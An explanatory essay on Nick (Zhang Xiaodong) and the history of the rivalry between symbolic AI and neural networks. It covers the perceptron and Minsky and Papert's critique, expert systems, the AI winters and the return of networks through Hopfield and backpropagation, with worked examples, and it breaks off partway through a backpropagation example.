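# Nick on the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks

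## Who Nick is and how he describes the two schools of AI

Nick (尼克) is the pen name of Nick Zhang (张晓东, Zhang Xiaodong), a Chinese writer on the history and philosophy of science, born on 30 August 1963. His *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能简史) came out in 2017, with a second edition in 2021 and a third in 2026. Much of the history of artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest between two schools. Symbolic AI builds intelligence by applying logical inference to symbols and rules that people write down. Connectionism uses networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. Symbolic AI led the field for decades, but today's language models come from connectionism.

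Nick graduated from Tianjin University in 1985, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 1988 and from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in 1992. He worked at Harvard and at Hewlett-Packard, moved to Silicon Valley in the mid-1990s, and began investing in internet and AI start-ups in 2010. In 2016 he founded the Wuzhen Institute in Wuzhen, near Shanghai, and he is its chairman. His history appeared in 2017. The newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* named it one of its ten books of that year, and the National Library of China recommended it in 2018 as part of its Wenjin Book Award. In 2018 Nick also won the Wu Wenjun Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Award, named after a mathematician who worked on proving geometry theorems by machine. His other books include a volume on philosophy (哲学评书, 2014) and *Turing Understood* (理解图灵, 2024).

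Long before writing the history, Nick worked on the theory of neural networks. In October 1992, as Xiao-Dong Zhang, he published a five-page paper, "Complexity of Neural Network Learning in the Real Number Model", at a workshop on physics and computation. Complexity theory studies how the number of steps in a calculation grows with the size of the problem. A neural network is a system of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections, and the usual question is how much work it takes to find connection settings that reproduce a given list of examples. The "real number model" is an idealisation that treats every quantity as an exact real number, with infinitely many digits, and counts each addition or multiplication as one step. No actual computer works like that. The gap between exact quantities and finite strings of digits comes up again in Nick's *What Is Computation?* (2026), where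 the opposition of continuous and discrete is one of the themes.

### One task, two methods

The task of getting a machine to tell a capital T from a capital L shows the difference between the schools. Each letter is drawn on a three-by-three grid, with the cells numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. The T blackens the top row and the middle column, which are cells 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The L blackens the left column and the bottom row, which are cells 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9.

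A symbolic programmer thinks about what a T is and writes down a definition. A T is a horizontal stroke with a vertical stroke hanging from its middle, and an L is a vertical stroke with a horizontal stroke running to the right from its foot. The programmer must also define "stroke" (two or more black cells in a line is enough). The program then only has to find the strokes, compare their arrangement with the definitions and conclude which letter it is. A person supplied all the knowledge in the program, and other people can read it.

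A connectionist writes nothing about strokes. Each cell becomes an input, worth 1 if the cell is black and 0 if it is white, and a connection runs from each input to a single output unit. Every connection has a weight, the number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The output unit adds up the weights of the black cells. If the total is above zero the answer is T, otherwise L:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ > 0 means T.

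All nine weights start at zero, so the network starts with no information about letters. The trainer shows it a T. The total is 0, which counts as L. This is wrong, so the training procedure adds 1 to the weight of every black cell. The trainer then shows it an L. Two of the L's black cells, 1 and 8, are also black in the T and now have weight 1, so the total is 2 and the answer is T. This time the total is too high, so the procedure subtracts 1 from the weight of every black cell.

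| Cells | In the T | In the L | Weight after the first correction | Weight after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | black | white | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 7, 9 | white | black | 0 | −1 |
| 1, 8 | black | black | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | white | white | 0 | 0 |

From here on the T scores 3 and the L scores −3, and both answers are right. The cells that the two letters share have dropped to zero because they don't help tell the letters apart, though nobody programmed that into the network.

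Each method fails on a case the other handles. If cell 3 of the T is left white by mistake, the network still scores 2 and answers correctly. The rule fails because the vertical stroke now hangs from the end of the horizontal one, and the programmer has to write an exception. If the whole T instead moves down one row, so that cells 4, 5, 6 and 8 are black, the rule still works because it describes how the strokes lie relative to each other, not where they are on the page. The network's total is −1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 0, so it answers L. More examples with letters in different places would help, but having only a single layer of weights limits how much the network can improve.

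This little network is a simple perceptron, the learning network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Larger networks have more layers of units between input and output, and training networks with many layers is called deep learning. When such a network makes a mistake, it is hard to tell which of its many weights caused it. Backpropagation solves this problem by computing how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error, so that training can correct them all. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best-known product of the symbolic school is the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, for instance in medical diagnosis.

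### What the schools have in common

In his writing on Alan Turing, Nick takes up whether a machine can have human intelligence at all, a question that comes before the choice between symbolic AI and neural networks. He starts with the Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936. It consists of a tape divided into cells and a simple mechanism that reads a cell, writes a symbol there and moves left or right. In *为什么是图灵* ("Why Turing?"), an essay for the Chinese journal *Mathematical Culture*, Nick (尼克, 2023) illustrates it by multiplying 5 by 3. In binary, the problem is the row of marks 101\*11 and the result is 1111. The machine turns the first into the second by changing marks according to fixed rules, without understanding what a number is.

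The Church–Turing thesis, which Nick treats as the foundation of computer science, holds that no computing device is more general than this one. Nick separates three versions of it, each stronger than the last:

1. Every computing device is equivalent to a Turing machine.
2. The computation that a person carries out by following an algorithm is equivalent to a Turing machine.
3. Human intelligence is equivalent in power to a Turing machine.

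Nick writes that almost all theoretical computer scientists accept the first version, though nobody can prove it as a theorem because it covers devices that nobody has thought of yet. He calls it a pragmatic consensus and a matter of conviction. The logician Kurt Gödel accepted the first two versions but rejected the third, because he thought there might be mental processes that no mechanical procedure could carry out. Accepting the third means accepting that "man is a machine", and Nick considers this the ultimate philosophical question of AI.

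The thesis does not favour either school. The letter-reading network multiplies and adds, and a Turing machine can do that as well as it can apply rules about strokes, provided the weights have finitely many digits. This argument does not cover exact real numbers, which the model in the 1992 paper uses, but computers do not store them. A symbolic researcher and a connectionist can therefore agree on the third version and still disagree about everything that matters in their research. Someone who sides with Gödel has no more reason to expect a full human mind from a network than from a set of rules.

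The word "symbol" has a broad and a narrow sense. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opens her book on AI, *The Roots of Artificial Intelligence*, by describing digital computers as essentially symbol manipulators, which push around combinations of 0 and 1. In that broad sense, a neural network running on a computer manipulates symbols too. In the symbolic school's narrower sense, symbols stand for things people have concepts for, such as a stroke, a disease or a chess piece, and programs reason with them.

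The distinction affects how to read the school's physical symbol system hypothesis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, put it forward in 1976. The economist Zhu Jiaming (朱嘉明, 2026), in *AI歷史的重要里程碑* ("Important Milestones in the History of AI"), summarises it as the claim that the operation of a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for intelligent behaviour. If zeros and ones count as symbols, every program qualifies and a connectionist has nothing to object to. If symbols must stand for concepts, an intelligent network with no such symbols would refute the claim that they are necessary.

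Turing belongs to neither camp. His 1936 machine manipulates symbols according to rules. But his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which in Nick's view marked out the boundaries of AI, has a section on learning machines. There Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. Zhu reads this as an anticipation of deep learning. That reading is generous, since a child's mind could also learn by acquiring rules, but the proposal does show that learning was part of AI before the field had a name.

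### Dartmouth, 1956

The name came from John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He and Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on thinking machines. Computers of the time could barely play tic-tac-toe, as Hertog (2026) writes in the college's alumni magazine, but McCarthy hoped to have a model of such a machine by the summer of 1956.

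The four signed their proposal on 31 August 1955. It rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every aspect of learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Both schools can agree to that, since the symbolic programmer precisely describes the reasoning and the connectionist the learning procedure. The proposal listed neural networks among its seven topics, alongside language, abstraction and self-improvement.

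The meeting opened on 18 June 1956 and lasted eight weeks. The proposal was for ten participants, but McCarthy later listed 47, most of whom visited briefly. According to Zhu, only McCarthy, Minsky and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Instead of a programme of lectures, people took turns leading a discussion in a classroom on the top floor of the mathematics department. They disagreed on how to proceed. *Split personality*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes some as wanting to emulate the neurons of the brain and others as putting their hopes in symbolic mathematics.

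The symbolic side had stronger work to present. Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Zhu repeats the judgement that it was the most important scientific result of the meeting and perhaps the only one, though the audience received it coolly. Minsky sketched on paper a machine that would prove geometry theorems by drawing a figure and using it to find the intermediate steps. Rochester passed the idea to Herbert Gelernter, a colleague at IBM, who published a working version in 1960.

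Other contributions are harder to assign to a school. Arthur Samuel talked about his checkers program, which scored possible moves and improved its scoring through play. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby discussed his homeostat, an electromechanical device that adapted to changes in its surroundings. Solomonoff noted that the homeostat had no memory of earlier solutions and that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of its parts.

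Zhu takes the homeostat, and in part Samuel's program, as the beginning of a third school, behaviourism, in which intelligence arises from a cycle of perception and action with no internal symbols. On this account, the meeting contained the beginnings of three traditions. Three is probably a better count than two, although Samuel's program fits the scheme badly. It adjusted numbers based on results, much as a connectionist would, but it was not a neural network. The labels were not settled either. In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, an essay on Minsky's early view of AI, Mitchell contrasts symbols with cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals.

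It is unclear how much of AI began at Dartmouth. The college calls the summer the birth of the field, but McCarthy was more guarded. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he set out to discuss how far it was the beginning of AI, and warned that he was writing from memory and that the job needed a historian. Solomonoff thought the project had not been very inspiring, and that one of its main benefits was discovering how low the level of thinking in the field was.

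Solomonoff did notice, however, that over the summer interest moved from neural networks and numerical methods towards symbolic ones, and from general learning systems towards programs for particular problems. He had some part in this. During the meeting he filled 175 pages with notes, including a plan for an "inductive inference machine" that would predict how a sequence of symbols continues from the part already seen. Minsky later said that Solomonoff's early work on this had led him to give up modelling neural networks and turn to symbolic AI. This is odd, because the machine was meant to learn from examples, which is what connectionists are supposed to care about. But it would have learned using symbols instead of a network, and the network is what Minsky gave up in 1956. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a mathematical case against the simplest form of neural network, the perceptron.

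## The perceptron and the critique by Minsky and Papert

Frank Rosenblatt came to the perceptron from psychology. Chen Guanrong (陈关荣, 2021), in a short biography, describes him as a shy man who dissected bats by day to study how brains learn and watched the sky at night from a home-made observatory. Rosenblatt earned his doctorate at Cornell in 1956 and went to work at a Cornell research laboratory in Buffalo. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had already described networks of simplified nerve cells that switch on when their combined input passes a threshold, but the connections between these cells never changed. According to the University of Houston's *Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron*, Rosenblatt started from the observation that connections in the brain grow stronger or weaker with experience.

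Dobson and Mosteirin (2025) describe the perceptron's design in *perceptron*, a book of poems and documents about Rosenblatt. Sensory units form a grid of 20 by 20 points, which works as a retina. Each one sends signals to several association units, through connections that make the receiving unit either more or less likely to switch on. The association units add up what they receive and pass signals to a smaller number of response units, which give the answer. In the Mark I, the machine the Buffalo laboratory built, the retina was 400 photocells, and electric motors turned the dials that stored the weights. The wiring from the photocells to the association units was random and fixed. Only the weights between the association and response units changed, so the machine had a single layer of adjustable weights.

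On 7 July 1958, before the perceptron was built as a machine, reporters gathered at the US Weather Bureau in Washington to watch a simulation of it learn on an IBM 704 mainframe, as the online history Neuron Makers recounts in *Genesis*. The program learned to sort cards with squares on the left half from cards with squares on the right half. The next day's *New York Times*, quoted by the blog luckyplz in *AI died twice. And it was revived twice* (2026), reported that the Navy, which was paying for the research, expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

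Rosenblatt was usually more careful than that. In 1960 he described his aim as duplicating human learning "if it is possible to do so", and as studying a broad class of networks that included biological nervous systems. But when *The New Yorker* asked him in 1958 what the perceptron could not do, he named love, hope and despair, implying that it could do a great deal else. In his book *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) he admitted that the early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and called a perceptron "first and foremost a brain model". Minsky and Papert would treat it as a device for computing, and some of the quarrel comes from that difference, since a brain model can be interesting even if it reads letters badly.

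### The learning rule and its guarantee

The network that distinguished T from L already used a reduced form of Rosenblatt's rule. In the full version, the unit has a weight for each input and a bias b, a constant that shifts the threshold. Its output is 1 if w·x + b > 0 and 0 otherwise, where w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. After each example, the trainer adds η(target − output)x to the weights and η(target − output) to the bias, where η sets the step size. When the output is correct, target − output is zero, so the weights and bias stay the same.

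Logical AND is a small enough task to follow by hand. There are two inputs, and the output should be 1 only if both are 1. The weights and the bias start at zero, η is 1, and the trainer goes through the examples (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) again and again. These are all the corrections the rule makes:

| Correction | Example | Score w·x + b | Target | New w₁ | New w₂ | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
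| 1 | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 7 | (1,1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 9 | (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 10 | (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

With weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −2, the four scores are −2, −1, 0 and 1, and every answer is right. The training looks aimless because correcting the answer to one example often makes another wrong, and it isn't obvious that the process has to end.

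The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the learning rule makes only a finite number of corrections, wherever the weights start, if some choice of weights and bias gets every example right. With two inputs, this condition means that a straight line can separate the examples with target 1 from those with target 0. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

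The proof treats the bias as one more weight, whose input is always 1. Suppose some solution of length 1 puts every score on the correct side of zero by at least γ, and no example is longer than R. If the weights start at zero and η = 1, each correction moves them at least γ in the direction of that solution. But the rule only corrects when the score is at zero or on the wrong side, so each correction adds at most R² to the squared length of the weights. After k corrections, their length is therefore at least kγ and at most R√k, so k ≤ (R/γ)². For AND, this gives a limit of 51 corrections, and the run above needed 10.

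This was a strong result for its time. Rosenblatt had a learning machine and a proof that it would learn any task its weights could express, but the proof did not show which tasks those were.

### What a single layer cannot compute

Marvin Minsky had first-hand experience with neural networks. In 1951, seven years before Rosenblatt's demonstration, he built a machine that learned to find its way through a maze. An obituary in the journal *科技导报* (2016) calls it the world's first neural network simulator. He later wrote his doctoral thesis on learning machines. He and Rosenblatt had both attended the Bronx High School of Science, a year apart. Minsky's co-author, Seymour Papert, was a mathematician who had worked with the child psychologist Jean Piaget.

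The best-known example from their book, *Perceptrons* (1969), is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, a single threshold unit would have to satisfy four conditions.

- (0,0) must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- (1,0) must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the conditions for (1,0) and (0,1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding those for (0,0) and (1,1) gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no such weights exist. Running the trainer with the same settings as for AND puts the weights into a loop. From the third pass on, the unit gets all four examples wrong and ends each pass with the weights it had at the start of that pass.

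This alone need not have troubled Rosenblatt, because his machine had association units between the retina and the output. If one of these units switches on only when both cells are black, the response unit can compute exclusive-or by giving that unit a weight of −2 and each single cell a weight of 1. Minsky and Papert allowed for fixed detectors of this kind and wanted to know how many cells a detector has to cover.

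To compute parity, a perceptron needs at least one detector that covers every cell of the retina. Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of cells, so the output should be 1 if the number of black cells is odd. Suppose that every detector leaves out at least one cell. Add up the scores of all the odd patterns and subtract the scores of all the even ones. Flipping a cell that a detector does not cover switches the pattern between odd and even but leaves the detector's output unchanged. Each detector's contributions therefore cancel in pairs, and the total is zero. But if the perceptron worked, every odd pattern would score above zero and no even pattern would, so the total would be positive. At least one detector must therefore cover the whole retina, which on the Mark I means 400 photocells.

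Even such a detector may not be enough in practice. If each detector only checks whether all its cells are black, and the weights are whole numbers, the detector that covers all n cells needs a weight of at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. For 400 cells, that number has 121 digits. Minsky and Papert wrote of coefficients growing so fast "as to be physically meaningless", a phrase that Dobson and Mosteirin use in one of their poems.

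A figure is connected if it is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert needed only four figures to show that detectors confined to small regions fail to recognize this property. Each figure has three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one.

| Left end joins the middle bar to | Right end joins the middle bar to | In one piece? |
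|---|---|---|
| top | top | no, the bottom bar is loose |
| top | bottom | yes |
| bottom | top | yes |
| bottom | bottom | no, the top bar is loose |

If the bars are long enough, no detector covers both ends. The total score is then the sum of a contribution from the left end, one from the right end, and a constant. This is exclusive-or again, with the two ends as the inputs, and the same four inequalities rule it out. Detectors made of a few cells scattered across the retina also fail, because the number of cells they need grows without limit as the retina gets larger. The University of Washington's *History of Neural Networks Research* cites this result, but not exclusive-or, in its one-line summary of the book.

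An ordinary program can do this task easily. It starts at one black cell, marks the black cells next to it, then the neighbours of those, and finally checks whether any black cell is still unmarked. The program works in steps and keeps a record of where it has been, and a single layer of weights can do neither. However, the result is a weaker objection to a brain model than it looks, since people can't do the task at a glance either. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two tangled patterns, one in a single piece and the other not, and most readers have to trace the lines to tell which is which.

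### What they proved and what they guessed

A second layer removes the obstacle to exclusive-or. Two hidden units, so called because they lie between the inputs and the output, both receive the two inputs:

- h₁ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 > 0, so it computes OR.
- h₂ is 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, so it computes AND.
- The output is 1 if h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 > 0.

For (0,0), both hidden units are 0 and the output's score is −0.5. For (1,0) and (0,1), only h₁ is 1 and the score is 0.5. For (1,1), both are 1 and the score is −0.5 again. A chain of 399 such networks, each combining the result so far with one new cell, computes parity for the whole Mark I retina with 1,197 units and no large weights.

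Minsky already knew this. In *A short history of neural networks*, a 2011 interview, he explains that one kind of artificial neuron computes "and", another "or" and a third "not", and that these three can be combined to build any more complicated machine. He dates the logic behind this to the beginning of the twentieth century. So nobody involved thought that networks in general were unable to compute exclusive-or.

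The difficulty was training the hidden units. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with its target, and a hidden unit has no target. If the exclusive-or network gives a wrong answer, the fault could lie with h₁, h₂ or the output unit, and the rule provides no way to determine which. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt tried procedures for passing corrections back to earlier layers but found none that worked reliably. Backpropagation did not come into general use until the 1980s.

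Minsky and Papert had no theorem on whether the virtues of the simple perceptron carry over to many layers. Near the end of their book, they wrote that they saw no reason why they should. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. Elsewhere in the book, they warned that intuition was still weak in the field of computation, so they had reason to be wary of their own.

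The guess was wrong about what networks would achieve, but it was not foolish. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied networks of three threshold units, two of them hidden and one the output. They proved that deciding whether such a network can fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Layered networks in general have no equivalent of the convergence theorem. They turned out to learn well in practice anyway, but mathematics alone could not have settled in 1969 whether they would.

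### Did the book stop the research?

Popular histories tend to blame Minsky. Neuron Makers says he ran a campaign that buried the perceptron, and luckyplz calls Perceptrons a death sentence. Zhu also describes a decisive blow, which nearly halted neural network research for more than ten years, but attributes it to readers who mistook a result about single-layer perceptrons for a refutation of neural networks as a whole. Zhu adds that the book said more layers might overcome the limits, which is too kind given the remark about sterility. Readers who concluded that layered networks were hopeless had misread the theorems, but that was roughly what Minsky and Papert believed.

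Minsky and Papert gave a different account. In the prologue to the 1988 edition, they wrote that progress "had already come to a virtual halt" before they published, because the field lacked adequate basic theories. Papert was franker in an essay of the same year, where he asked whether he and Minsky had tried to kill connectionism. He admitted that there was some hostility behind their research and that they had thought people were wasting money and effort on perceptrons. Both men had an interest in the answer, as did Patrick Winston, a former student of Minsky's who later ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* (Wenz, 2017) quotes Winston as saying that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up".

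Still, some evidence on their side doesn't depend on their word. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group had built a layered network called Madaline, found no general way to train all its layers, and turned to adaptive filters for signals well before 1969. The Stanford Research Institute had a learning machine called Minos, but by the late 1960s its researchers were working on Shakey, a robot that planned its actions by logic. Rosenblatt himself was injecting rats with brain extracts from trained rats to see whether learned behaviour would transfer. The three best-known groups had all moved some of their effort elsewhere, so a book published in 1969 cannot be the whole explanation.

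The fullest study of the quarrel is Olazaran's doctoral thesis in the sociology of science, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). It draws on interviews with participants and describes a controversy that closed against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. Olazaran treats the crisis of the early networks separately from the closing of the debate. He argues that evidence alone never ends a scientific dispute, because people can always interpret a result in another way. In his view, one side wins by gathering more allies, resources and persuasive arguments, and its technical superiority is a result of winning and cannot be the cause.

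This goes too far for the theorems. The four inequalities contradict each other regardless of who has the funding, and no ally could have made a single-layer perceptron compute parity from small detectors. But the future of the field depended instead on the step from one layer to many, where neither side had a proof, and here Olazaran's account fits well. Minsky's standing and the book's mathematical rigour lent weight to an opinion that the mathematics did not support. Oregon State University's *Brief History of Perceptron Algorithm* still attributes the halt to the perceptron's failure on examples that no line can separate, though that failure was more a reason to add a layer than to stop.

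The book probably did more to keep researchers away from neural networks than to drive them out in the first place. Olazaran argues that once a controversy closes, the losing side finds it harder every year to make its case, as the field comes to take the winners' view for granted. Connectionists also lost their best-known advocate when Rosenblatt drowned in a boating accident on Chesapeake Bay on 11 July 1971, his forty-third birthday.

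## Why both schools lost support and how neural networks returned

By the time Rosenblatt died, symbolic AI had results that no neural network could match. Some of the best were in automated theorem proving, where a program derives theorems from axioms by the rules of logic. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a computer at Princeton to decide whether statements about adding whole numbers were true. Davis later wrote that its great triumph was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist then proved 38 of the first 52 theorems they gave it from *Principia Mathematica*. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang's program proved more than 200 theorems from the same book in about three minutes of computing, on the same model of IBM machine that Rosenblatt used for his demonstration that July.

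In 1965 Alan Robinson showed that a single rule of inference, resolution, is enough for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". To prove a statement, the program assumes its opposite and looks for a contradiction. Aventine's *Artificial Intelligence / Timeline* illustrates symbolic AI with the inference that anyone in Manhattan must be in New York City, because Manhattan is in New York City. To prove that Alice is in New York City, a resolution program would start from three statements: anyone in Manhattan is in New York City, Alice is in Manhattan, and Alice is not in New York City.

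1. Ann is not in Manhattan, or Ann is in New York City.
2. Ann is in Manhattan.
3. Ann is not in New York City. (This is the opposite of the conclusion.)

Resolution takes two statements, removes a claim from one and its denial from the other, and joins what remains. Combining statements 1 and 3 this way leaves "Ann is not in Manhattan". Combining that with statement 2 leaves nothing, which is the contradiction. If a conclusion follows from the axioms, resolution can always reach it in a finite number of steps, but there is no limit on how many.

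Wu Wenjun, for whom Nick's 2018 award is named, avoided the search in geometry. Wu's method, from the late 1970s, turns the assumptions of a theorem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points and divides the conclusion by them. A remainder of zero means the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases such as a triangle with no area. By 1988 Shang-Ching Chou had proved 512 geometry theorems this way. General provers matured much more slowly. In *Automation of Mathematical Induction as Part of the History of Logic*, Moore and Wirth estimate that they took about half a century to become useful to anyone outside the field.

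### Expert systems

Expert systems seemed likely to produce useful results sooner. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell and Simon had thought that enough structured facts and premises would eventually produce broad intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford took the narrower approach of collecting what specialists know about one subject. Its best-known program, MYCIN, identified the bacteria behind serious infections and recommended antibiotics. One of its rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive (it keeps a certain purple stain), is round and grows in clumps, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is staphylococcus.

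MYCIN reasoned backwards from the question, as follows.

1. The goal is to identify the organism, so the program collects every rule whose conclusion names one, including the rule about staphylococcus.
2. This rule has three conditions. The program looks for other rules that could establish them and, where there are none, asks the doctor.
3. The doctor is sure that the organism is gram-positive and round (1.0 each) and fairly sure about the clumps (0.8).
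4. All three conditions must hold, so the program takes the lowest figure and multiplies it by the strength of the rule: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
5. Suppose another rule supports staphylococcus with strength 0.4. It closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to certainty, and the total becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

The doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information, and the program would display the rule it was working on. In a test published in 1979, specialists who did not know who had written each prescription accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations for ten meningitis cases, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the Stanford faculty.

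The commercial success was XCON, which determined the parts needed for each customer's order of a DEC computer. A University of New Hampshire lecture timeline credits it with saving $40 million by 1986, though the usual estimate is $40 million a year. *The State of the Art* (Johnson, 1984) describes companies selling tools for building such programs for financial planning, medical diagnosis, geological exploration and microelectronic circuit design.

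But the rules were expensive to maintain. By the late 1980s XCON had about 6,200 of them, and DEC expected to change half every year as its products changed. Any two rules can interfere with each other, and 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. Combining the strengths of rules could also introduce errors. If the two rules about staphylococcus both relied on the same laboratory observation, the formula in step 5 would count that observation twice, and nothing in the program would show it.

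Expert systems also could not detect when a case lay outside their subject. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN, given a case of cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before then. Nobody had thought to write this down because every doctor knows it.

### Was there a first winter?

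Symbolic AI had already lost support once, in the 1970s. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a theorem prover has ten possible moves at each step, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences. At a million sequences per second, checking them all would take about three million years, and a computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps further in the same time. After the report, serious AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities.

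In the United States the cause was mostly money. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and its research agency, DARPA, then became stricter about open-ended AI work. DARPA spent about $15 million on speech-understanding research between 1971 and 1976 and then stopped. The New Hampshire timeline lists speech recognition among the failures that brought on the AI winter. That is harsh, since one of the programs, Harpy, met the target of handling a thousand words, though only in sentences from a very restricted grammar.

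Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, doubts that this winter happened. He argues in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the AI research community grew steadily throughout the 1970s. Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both been through that decade, remembered it differently. According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, the term first appeared in a 1984 debate where they warned businesses that enthusiasm was again out of control. Such memories should be treated with caution because, as Garvey (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, insiders wrote most histories of AI, usually from an American point of view. Both versions can be true, because a field can lose a major sponsor and still gain members. The British funding cut was real, but "winter" is too strong a word for what happened in the United States.

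### The boom and collapse of the 1980s

The second winter, which nobody disputes, followed a boom that governments had largely paid for. Japan's government was the most ambitious. Its trade ministry set out to overtake American and European technology with a "Fifth Generation" of computers. According to the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2020), the plan was to run knowledge-based and logic-based AI on highly parallel machines, an area where the West had made little progress. Jiang Mianheng (江绵恒, 2020), in the same newspaper, gives the planned budget as $850 million over about ten years.

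Jiang also credits Feigenbaum with a large part in the boom, for the expert systems and for a book that presented the Japanese project as a challenge to the world. In response, DARPA planned to spend about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme, and Britain set up a £350 million programme ten years after the Lighthill report.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after spending more than $400 million. Its engineers built parallel inference machines, but ordinary computers had improved so fast that few people wanted special ones, and drawing inferences faster did not reduce the work of writing rules. Ordinary computers had already replaced specialized ones in the United States, where companies sold expensive machines designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. That market, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because cheaper desktop workstations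 could run the same programs.

Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Start-ups lost their investors, and grants became harder to get. The market turned against AI's promises and label more than against rule-based software, which companies called "business logic" in the 1990s and which remained central to network security.

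### Hopfield and backpropagation

Neural networks came back while expert systems were still selling well, so their return was not just a response to the decline of expert systems. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that works as a memory. Every unit has the value +1 or −1, and the weight between two units is the same in both directions. To store the pattern (+1, −1, +1), Hopfield's rule sets each weight to the product of the two units' values, which gives w₁₂ = −1, w₁₃ = +1 and w₂₃ = −1. If the network starts from a damaged copy, (+1, +1, +1), the second unit receives (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −2. Because this is negative, the unit switches to −1, which restores the stored pattern.

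Hopfield also proved that such a network always settles down if its units change one at a time. The proof uses a quantity called energy, E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where s is a unit's value and the sum covers every pair of units once. In the example, E falls from 1 to −3. A unit switches only when its value disagrees with the sign of its input, and each switch lowers E. The network has finitely many states, so the switching has to stop. Hopfield's work brought physicists into the field, because they already knew the mathematics from studying magnets. But the network had no hidden units, so it did not solve the problem that Rosenblatt had failed to solve.

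Backpropagation brought neural networks back. The University of Washington timeline credits it to Paul Werbos in 1974, David Parker in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying method of calculation in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. With so many inventors, the field can hardly have lacked the idea. Werbos had it twelve years before the famous 1986 paper, but few people were listening and computers were slow.

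The method requires units whose output changes smoothly. A threshold unit's output either stays the same or jumps, so it is usually impossible to tell whether a small change in a weight helped. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the threshold with the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the unit's total input. Its slope is easy to compute because it equals the output times (1 − output).

For example, a network with two hidden units might receive the exclusive-or input (1,0), whose target is 1. All weights from the inputs start at 0, and the weights from the hidden units to the output unit are 1 and −1. To keep the numbers short, the network has no biases and the step size is 1.

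In the forward pass, both hidden units have a total input of 0 and an output of 0.5. The output unit receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its output is also 0.5, which is 0.5 too low.

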